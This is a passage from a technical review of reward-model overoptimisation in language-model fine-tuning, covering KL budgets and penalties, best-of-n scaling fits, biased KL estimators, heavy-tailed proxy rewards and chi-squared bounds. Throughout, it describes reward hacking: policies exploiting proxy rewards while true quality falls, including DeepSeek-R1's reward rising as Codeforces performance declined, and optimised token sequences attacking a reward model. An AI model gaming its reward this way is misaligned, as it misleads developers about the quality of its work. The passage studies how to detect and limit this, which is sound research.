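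They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven values of this coefficient. The gold reward was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. In most settings, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence increased. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods. The largest model's runs with weak constraints did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

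The formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data may be too noisy to separate the two formulas. Each evaluation used 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Many of the points also come from separate runs with different coefficients, so a curve through them may not match the path of any single run.

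Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the original experiment with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They saw the same general pattern, but with clean labels a decline in gold reward under best-of-n was hard to observe even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. They had to mislabel a quarter of the training comparisons to make the decline clear. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, so for some proxies the best-of-n peak may lie at a larger n than anyone would use in practice.

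They also trained five proxies that differed only in their random seed. Some led to overoptimisation, but the one with the highest validation loss (the worst fit to held-out comparisons) did not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. The two findings are compatible if validation loss separates good proxies from bad ones over a wide range but not among near-identical ones. Validation loss would then be little help to a developer, who usually has one proxy and needs to know where it fails.

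Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a stronger reason to doubt that accuracy predicts the peak. They trained policies to write stories, using language-model judges as proxies and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold signal. Some proxy judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher gold peak.

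The location of the peak changed even more. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion one at around step 320. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion policy peaked at step 450, but only 460 steps were recorded, so its true peak may be later. The decline could also be steep. In one comparison, a 4-billion policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 points on the gold judge's Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was then at 542.

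The larger policy's earlier peak may be consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence, and Raychev and colleagues by training step. A larger policy that moved away from its starting point faster could reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The surviving divergence records from the story-writing runs are not good enough to check this.

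The height of the peak may be easier to predict. Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 16 of these runs, using the policy's size, the judge's size and the type of judge. It accounted for 95% of the variation in peak performance (the average of each run's five best checkpoints) across those runs, but they have not shown that it can predict new ones.

### Whether there is only one peak

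Both formulas allow only one turning point, so a clear decline would mean that the best model came earlier. Khalaf and colleagues state a similar theorem for a class of methods that includes best-of-n. If the gold reward is bounded and non-negative, its expected value changes direction at most once.

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and for those above the 99.99th, and 0 for the others. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward is then 0.09 with one draw, 0.71 with 25, 0.10 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy reward increases.

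With the sponge riddle, too, gold reward fell between n = 10 and n = 100 and later reached its highest value at n = 30,000, but only because the gold model wrongly gave the sentence about potholes a higher score. Averaging over many prompts gives a smoother curve, but it can hide the fact that different prompts peak at different values of n. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a model picked the best of N generated images. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at N = 32, but for one group of prompts it peaked at N = 20 and then fell by 0.6 points. A single stopping point therefore can't be best for every prompt.

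### What a fit made before the peak can say

Early in a run, the easiest thing to predict is whether the next small step will raise or lower the average gold reward. Under a simple model of training, the change is proportional to the covariance between gold and proxy reward within each prompt, averaged over prompts. If responses with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher gold rewards, the next step should raise the average gold reward. The gold reward peaks where this covariance reaches zero.

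The covariance at the start doesn't show when that will happen. In the earlier prompt with three possible responses, it is +0.012 under the reference policy. This positive value correctly predicts that gold reward will rise at first, but it doesn't predict that gold reward will fall once the worst response becomes common.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how long such a forecast stays accurate. They edited a reward model to reward features such as headings and lists more or less, and used the same kind of covariance to predict how each edit would affect later training. They fixed the forecasts before the runs began, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from each starting policy. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for the gap between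 proxy and gold reward and 0.89 for gold reward. By step 200, the ranking of these edits had reversed, although three real upgrades to the reward model kept their predicted order. *SimHack* (2026) reports a related limit, that how often a model exploits its reward at the outset does not determine when exploitation sets in.

Fitting a curve uses more of the early data, but the predicted peak depends on which curve the developer picks. Suppose gold reward is 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.445 at 4 nats. Both formulas can fit these two points exactly. The reinforcement learning formula gives a = 1 and b = 0.4, with a peak at 20 nats. The best-of-n formula gives a = 1.28 and b = 0.28, with a peak at only 5.3 nats. Between the two points the curves are almost the same, and the difference of about 0.035 at 2.25 nats could easily be hidden by evaluation noise.

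Choosing the wrong formula does more harm when it makes the developer stop too late than too early. If the peak is at 20 nats and the developer stops at 5.3, the loss is 14% of the peak gain. If the peak is at 5.3 and the developer continues to 20, the loss is 89%. It is hard to choose a formula for direct preference methods, because Rafailov and colleagues found that both fit about equally well.

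Measurement noise does less damage than the wrong formula. If the reinforcement learning formula is correct but the reading at 4 nats is 0.05 too high or too low, the predicted peak moves to 33 or 13 nats. Stopping at either point would lose less than 4% of the peak gain.

Measuring the gold reward at 9 nats would distinguish the two formulas, because the reinforcement learning formula predicts 1.68 and still rising, while the best-of-n formula predicts 1.34 and already falling. A developer who has saved the checkpoint near 5 nats can train on to 9, measure again, and return to the checkpoint if the gold reward has fallen.

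## In what sense is a KL budget a stopping rule?

A KL budget is a stopping rule that depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The developer sets a limit on the KL divergence in advance, tracks the divergence during training, and stops when the divergence reaches the limit. This requires no gold reward measurements during the run, so the developer must choose the limit using what they already know about where the gold reward peaks.

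Developers restrain runs in three other ways. A KL penalty lowers the proxy reward by β times the divergence, and the policy settles where moving further would add more penalty than proxy reward. A step limit ends the run after a fixed number of updates. A per-update limit restricts how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. In the simplest setting, the budget, the penalty and the step limit each determine where the policy ends up on the same path, while the per-update limit controls only how fast the policy moves along it.

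### Why the limits are equivalent in the simplest case

Suppose there is one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the developer knows the proxy reward r(y) of each response y exactly, and the policy can give the responses any probabilities. If q is the reference policy, the best policy under a penalty of β is

p\*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to r(y) = β·ln(p\*(y)/q(y)) + β·ln Z and substitute this into the penalised reward of any policy p:

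E_p[r] − β·KL(p ‖ q) = β·ln Z − β·KL(p ‖ p\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and is zero only when p = p\*. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the same formula to trace how divergence and true reward change as the penalty weakens.

Now remove the penalty and train by exponentiated gradient. Each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(h·r(y)), where h is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Doing this t times is the same as multiplying once by exp(h·t·r(y)). The policy after t steps is therefore the penalised optimum with

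β = 1/(h·t).

A hard KL budget leads to the same path as a KL penalty. Because p\* maximises the penalised reward, no policy with the same or smaller divergence can have a higher proxy reward. The divergence grows as the exponent 1/β increases, and a hard budget selects the point where the divergence equals the budget.

The result extends to decisions with several steps. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that running natural policy gradient continuously for a time t gives exactly the optimum with a penalty of 1/t. Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The proof assumes exact rewards and a separate probability for every action in every situation. With updates of finite size, the match is only approximate in these longer problems.

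### A three-response example

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The second response is good, and the third is a rare exploit with the highest proxy reward. With h = 0.1, training proceeds as follows.

| Exponent | Step | Equivalent penalty | KL (nats) | Probability of exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
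| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 8% | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.33 | 2.49 | 60% | 1.46 | −0.33 |

Gold reward peaks at an exponent of about 1.2. Stopping at step 12, training to convergence with a penalty of 0.83, and halting at a KL divergence of 0.21 nats all give the same policy. At first the good response gains more probability than the exploit because it starts out nine times as common. But each step multiplies the exploit's probability by a larger factor, and by step 19 the gain in gold reward is gone.

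The three limits no longer lead to the same policy if the proxy differs from the one the developer tuned them for. If every proxy reward doubles, the peak moves to step 6 and the right penalty doubles to 1.67, but the right budget is still 0.21 nats because the policy follows the same path, only faster.

The difference is larger if the exploit's proxy reward turns out to be 20 instead of 2. Training for twelve steps, or with a penalty of 0.83, then puts almost all the probability on the exploit and gives a gold reward of −1. A budget of 0.21 nats limits the exploit's probability to about 13% and gives a gold reward of −0.04, which is still worse than not training but much better than −1.

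Such extreme errors can come from having too little data. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, the true rewards of three responses are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the standard fitting method scores it infinitely far above the first.

### Limits on each update

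In the three-response example, each of the first twelve steps moves the policy at most about 0.002 nats from the previous policy. These movements sum to 0.015 nats, but the policy ends up 0.21 nats from the reference policy. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so small steps in a consistent direction produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of the individual ones. A cap of 0.002 nats on each update would slow the later steps but never halt the run.

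*LoGRA* (2026), which describes a more efficient way to compute updates for large models, lowers its per-update limit from 0.0002 to 0.00002 over 300 updates. A step limit ended its runs with 27-billion-parameter models after 200 updates, when the schedule still allowed the policy to change by about 0.000065 per update.

The term "KL penalty" can refer to either kind of restraint. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, so it had no reference policy. For a baseline using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each response against others to the same prompt, it instead penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch of responses. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. This sort of penalty can keep training stable without limiting how far the policy eventually moves.

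### Where the equivalence breaks down in neural networks

The exact calculation updates every response at every step, whereas real training updates only on the responses it samples. If an exploit has a 1% probability, there is an 85% chance that it won't appear in 16 samples for a prompt. Two runs with the same settings can therefore first sample the exploit at quite different steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

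A neural network also uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that makes one response more likely changes others too. The final policy then depends on the route taken in training as well as on the limit. One way to test this is to replace the reference with the current policy at intervals during training. In the exact case the exponents add up, so i rounds with a penalty of β end at the same policy as a single run with a penalty of β/i.

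In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed penalty. Weakening the fixed penalty did not close the gap. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training within each round moves the policy to regions where small changes barely affect the proxy reward, and that the proxy is more accurate there.

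Resets also helped two of the other three models on this task, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either method. On a second dataset, resets were slightly better for one model size and worse for two. The equivalence may therefore hold approximately in some setups, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acted like early stopping.

Gao and colleagues point out that some of the divergence may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose each response in the example comes in two equally good wordings, and training happens to shift their shares from 50–50 to 80–20. This shift alone uses 0.19 nats. A budget of 0.21 nats would then stop the run at a gold reward of about 0.11 instead of 0.144.

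### Errors in the KL estimate

There are too many possible responses to compute the divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate averages ln(p(y)/q(y)) over responses from the current policy. At the peak in the example, the true divergence is 0.21 nats, and an estimate from 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.08 nats. A developer who stops the first time the estimate crosses the budget will tend to stop too early.

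Developers often generate responses with one program and train with another, which can introduce a further error because the two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same model. *LoGRA* therefore subtracts an estimate of this mismatch from each update's KL limit, but never more than half the limit.

A penalty has another problem. Its effect on the policy depends on the gradient of the KL estimate, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is right on average. If developers add the simple estimate directly to the training loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but does not, on average, pull the policy back towards the reference.

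GRPO popularised a different estimate, q/p − 1 − ln(q/p), computed for each token (a word or piece of a word) and added to the loss. Its gradient is also biased. For a one-token response, it works out to the gradient of KL(q ‖ p), the divergence with the two policies swapped. The swapped divergence mainly penalises making common responses rare, and only slightly penalises making a rare response common. In the three-response example, a penalty of 0.83 on the swapped divergence produces a policy that chooses the exploit 55% of the time and has a gold reward of −0.48. The intended penalty would give a gold reward of 0.144.

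Shah and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the setup with unbiased gradients performed better on both mathematics and other subjects. Adding the simple estimate to the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a large open model, corrects GRPO's estimate for similar reasons. It reports that the uncorrected version produced noisy updates whose effects accumulated and lowered the quality of later samples. A penalty strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which estimate the developer used and where it entered the calculation.

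### Why a budget does not transfer between optimisers

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not which responses gained probability. Best-of-n shows the difference on the same three responses.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential reweighting at its peak | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.144 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Best-of-17, the best-of-n peak | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
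| Exponential reweighting, exponent 2.4 | 1.51 | 1.10 | −0.07 |

At 1.51 nats, best-of-n is at its peak, while exponential reweighting has already made the policy worse than the reference. Reweighting achieves the highest proxy reward possible for a given divergence, and here it does so by favouring the exploit. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards, so it makes no difference how far the exploit outscores the alternatives. A developer who applied the 0.21-nat budget to best-of-n would have to stop at three draws and would get a gold reward of 0.21, well under half of what 17 draws achieve.

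In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the difference went the other way, and reinforcement learning peaked at a larger KL divergence than best-of-n. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, although it gives consistent trends within one method. A budget tuned for best-of-n could therefore be too tight or too loose for reinforcement learning, depending on the proxy and the algorithm. The same risk applies to any change in the algorithm that alters how divergence accumulates during training, such as adding reference resets.

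Some researchers report KL divergence per response and others per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a budget of about 0.3 per token, because helpfulness fell beyond that point when already-trained models were fine-tuned on mathematics. For a 200-token response, this is a total divergence of about 60.

### How developers set limits in practice

In early work on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* adjusted the KL penalty to keep divergence near a chosen target, so that runs could be compared. It strengthened the penalty when divergence was above the target and weakened it when divergence was below. This is close to a KL budget, except that training continues after divergence reaches the target. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) instead chose the penalty using human ratings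 of the resulting models. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.

Other papers use KL divergence to reject whole runs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) halts a trial if the divergence grows by more than a set proportion at each of several consecutive steps. It also halts trials whose training reward drops sharply or stays at zero. These rules can save compute on unstable runs, but they would miss a slow drift past the peak in gold reward while the proxy reward is still rising.

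Many developers have recently dropped the KL penalty for rewards based on fixed rules, such as checking a final answer. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without it, and note that Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Their tests on school mathematics suggest why the choice depends on the reward. With a rule-based check, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 73% accuracy without the penalty and 72% with it. With a language-model judge, the same model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty but rose to 55.5% with it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports varying the penalty by subject and finding that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

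Without a KL penalty, a step limit may be the main restraint on the policy's total distance from its starting point. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools while reasoning, sets the KL penalty to zero and the maximum number of training steps to 1,000.

A KL penalty may not limit total distance much either if the reference policy is reset often, because it restrains only movement since the last reset. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that trained for 10,400 steps with a penalty of 0.001 and a new reference policy every 400 steps, or 26 rounds. If each round had reached its optimum in the exact setting, the combined effect would have been that of a single penalty of about 0.00004.

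The same paper gives a clear example of a step limit aimed at overoptimisation. The final reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps. The developers added general instruction data and rewards from models of human preference only in the last 400 steps, because they had found that training longer with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In a run they show as evidence, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

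This limit applies to one source of reward, not the whole run, so a developer can train at length on the more reliable rewards and only briefly on the less reliable ones. The 400-step figure should not carry over to other projects. In the exact case, how far the policy moves depends on the number of steps, the step size and the scale of the reward, so 400 steps at twice the learning rate could take it well past the peak.

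## How large should a KL budget be, and what does it guarantee?

A limit on KL divergence also limits how far gold reward can rise, whatever the training algorithm. Suppose the gold reward of the reference policy's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Then no policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise average gold reward by more than s√(2K). The largest possible gain is 2 standard deviations with a budget of 2 nats, and 4 standard deviations with 8 nats.

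### Why the gain cannot exceed s√(2K)

Let g be the gold reward minus its average under the reference policy. The identity behind the reweighting formula in the previous section implies that, for any policy and any positive number t,

t · E_policy[g] ≤ KL + ln E_ref[exp(t·g)].

For a normal distribution, the last term is t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can choose t = √(2K)/s, which minimises the right-hand side. Each term then equals s√(2K)/2, so their sum is s√(2K).

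A policy could reach this ceiling only by optimising the gold reward. Exponential reweighting would then shift the bell curve of gold rewards upwards without changing its width, and a shift of s√(2K) corresponds to a KL divergence of exactly K nats. If the policy optimises a proxy instead, and the two rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the average gold reward rises by ρ·s√(2K). If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, ρ is about 0.71.

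The ceiling also gives a minimum budget. A developer who wants a gain of 3 standard deviations must allow at least 4.5 nats and will probably need far more. In the earlier example using the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward peaked at 20 nats, where it reached 1.79 standard deviations against a ceiling of 6.3.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives the general form. The proof assumes only that ln E_ref[exp(t·g)] is at most t²s²/2 for every t. This condition, called sub-Gaussian tails, holds for every bounded reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, s is at most 0.5, so the ceiling is √(K/2). Once K reaches 2, this ceiling adds no information, because the gain cannot exceed 1 anyway. For somewhat heavier tails, the ceiling becomes s√(2K) + cK, where c depends on how heavy they are. With s = 1 and c = 0.5, a budget of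 8 nats allows a gain of up to 8 instead of 4. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed the ceiling, which rises only if the reference policy produces outstanding responses more often.

The ceiling keeps rising with K, so it does not explain why gold reward falls. Mroueh gets a decline only by also assuming that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows with divergence. The ceiling then becomes s√(2K) − δK′, where δ is the rate of overestimation and K′ is the divergence of the optimal policy for the gold reward under the same penalty. If K′ is close to K, this has the same shape as the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, with b = δ.

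### How much divergence the training data can support

So far the ceiling does not depend on how informative the proxy is. A proxy trained on ten comparisons cannot improve a policy much, however large the budget.

Aouad and colleagues model this with a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. This p is the overlap, because it determines how often a comparison made for one prompt is useful for another. The developer chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt, and the reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. The gain is then at most

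s√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the bound above. For the other part, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a response was never compared, its expected gold reward is just the average, so choosing it brings no expected gain. Any gain must therefore come from the compared responses that suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be the highest gold reward among them, measured from the average, or 0 if none is above average. Then

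exp(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(t·Z)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²s²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The proof holds however the developer fits the proxy, and it also covers noisy labels.

With M = 100,000 comparisons and an overlap of p = 0.01, the data term ln(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6 nats, and the largest possible gain is 3.90 standard deviations. Ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats but raises the largest possible gain to only 4.45. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the budget K grow in line with ln(pM), because a budget above ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the largest possible gain.

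The overlap p is hard to measure, and it matters as much as the amount of data. The data term would be 5.3 nats if p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, and 9.9 nats if p were 0.1.

They construct a case with a matching lower bound to show that the ceiling has the right shape. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which ranks them completely. For a new prompt, the policy randomly samples as many of the suitable ones as the KL budget allows and chooses the highest-ranked. The gain is at least a constant times s√min{K, ln(p√(2M))}.

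| Comparisons (p = 0.01) | Ceiling's data term (nats) | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) | Construction's data term (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 | 2.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.94 | 3.8 |

When both the budget and p√(2M) are very large, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. At 100,000 comparisons the bounds are much further apart. The construction ranks 447 responses, but only four or five of them suit a typical prompt. Choosing the best of those gains about 1.0 standard deviation.

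Comparing every pair is inefficient, though. The developer could instead compare each of 10,000 responses with 20 random others, which also takes 100,000 comparisons. About 100 of the responses would suit a given prompt, and about five of those would have won all 20 of their comparisons. If the labels contain no errors, choosing one of these five gains about 1.9 standard deviations. The best achievable gain in this example is therefore between 1.9 and 3.9 standard deviations, and 7.6 nats is only an upper limit on the useful budget.

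The theorem also does not show that exceeding the limit does harm. In the construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy and gold rewards are therefore equal for every policy that uses only those comparisons, so a larger budget can never lower gold reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than ln(pM) risks overoptimisation, but overoptimisation would require a proxy with worse errors than this one.

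### Testing the law on real reward models

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the total by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL of about 8.0 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

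The theory predicts that this highest reward grows like √(ln M). A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation across training sets. For the smallest proxy, √M accounted for only 80% and M for 57%. Exponential reweighting of the same responses gave almost identical results. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve still accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation.

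These results clearly show that more data brings diminishing returns, but they don't establish the exact law. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well as one in its square root (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured the square root.

The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule for choosing K. They don't test the size of the predicted gain either, because a and b are free to vary. Aouad and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, which can increase divergence through changes unrelated to reward. A budget of ln(pM) might therefore stop a real training run too early.

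### When a tiny budget allows a huge proxy reward

The ceilings above apply to the gold reward, but the proxy reward may have no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

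Suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 2. The reference policy then scores above 100,000 once in 10 billion responses. Now raise that probability to 0.001 by making those responses more likely in equal proportion and all others slightly less likely. The divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹⁰) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0161 − 0.0010,

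or about 0.015 nats. Each of these responses scores above 100,000, so the average proxy reward rises by at least 100 (and by about 200 for this distribution). With a threshold of 10 million and a probability of 0.00001, the proxy gain is just as large but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats.

With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e^−x, the same change, raising the probability of a score above 100,000 to 0.001, takes about 100 nats. With 0.015 nats, the largest possible proxy gain is 0.18.

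In the Pareto example, 99.9% of responses are as good as before. If the error is independent of gold reward, and the extreme scores come from the error, the remaining 0.1% are about average too. The developer sees the proxy reward jump and the divergence stay near zero, but gold reward hasn't improved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the theorem describes a lack of improvement, not damage.

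A KL penalty doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed. The reweighting formula divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. For such a reward, Z is infinite at any penalty strength β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Selecting for high proxy scores has a similar problem. If gold reward is standard normal and the proxy adds an independent error from the Pareto distribution above, responses with a proxy reward above 3 have an average gold reward of 0.84. This average falls to about 0.2 for proxy rewards above 10 and about 0.02 above 100, because stronger selection picks the responses with the largest errors. Gold reward can therefore rise and then fall even when error is independent of quality, which cannot happen with the light-tailed errors described earlier.

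The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An optimiser that learns from sampled responses would almost never see a response with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, unless it reached that response through a series of more common ones. Kwa and colleagues still expect a fixed KL cap to work badly with heavy-tailed error. They argue, informally and without a proof, that once the proxy reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

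### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except that the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. The chat responses matter more because no one would use random text as a reference policy.

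Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so they also used an optimiser to search for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL to raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

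These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error would usually make the total score heavy-tailed too. Stronger search could still find more extreme scores. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with token sequences that did not have to form sensible text. With a KL penalty, very high scores became more common than a normal distribution would predict.

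A developer can rule out this failure by giving the proxy reward a maximum. For example, if the reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL budget of 0.015 nats limits the increase in its average to at most 0.09. However, capping a reward can introduce other errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both hit the limit.

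### Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead

Let w be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of ln w over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of w over the same responses, minus 1. Making a response 10 million times as likely adds only about 16 to ln w, so it barely raises the KL divergence if the response is still rare. In the Pareto example, the KL divergence is 0.015, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

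If a reward has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference can raise the average reward by at most σ√χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and requires σ to be finite. For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, σ is infinite, so a chi-squared budget doesn't limit the proxy gain. With exponent 3, σ is 0.87, so a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the gain to 0.87, but a KL budget still sets no limit.

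Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to give a lower bound on the gold gain. They assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's responses. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

We can see why by measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the gold reward. By the inequality above, the policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², which adds at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² to the average proxy reward. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the gold reward.

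This bound can serve as a stopping rule. The developer estimates the correlation and the standard deviations once, using gold measurements on the reference policy's responses, and then tracks only the proxy gain and the divergence. The developer ends training when the guaranteed gold gain stops rising. The three-response example from the previous section, where ρ is 0.58, shows how this works under exponential reweighting.

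| Exponent | χ² | Guaranteed change in gold reward | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| 1.3 | 1.11 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| 2.0 | 6.99 | −0.024 | −0.024 |

The guarantee is highest at an exponent of about 1.3, and the true peak is at about 1.2. The match is unusually close because, with only three responses, the policy can change in few ways other than towards the gold reward or towards the error.

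The guarantee is usually much weaker. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards are normal with a correlation of 0.8. Under exponential reweighting, the chi-squared divergence is e^(2K) − 1, and the guaranteed gain falls to zero at about 0.9 nats. Even with a correlation of 0.95, it reaches zero at about 1.8 nats. Gold reward keeps rising in both cases, so a developer who followed this rule would stop far too early.

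The theorem also requires a positive, well-estimated correlation. If the exploit in the three-response example had a proxy reward of 20 instead of 2, the correlation would be negative and there would be no guarantee. A small sample that missed this rare exploit would give a misleadingly positive estimate. The policy must also never produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

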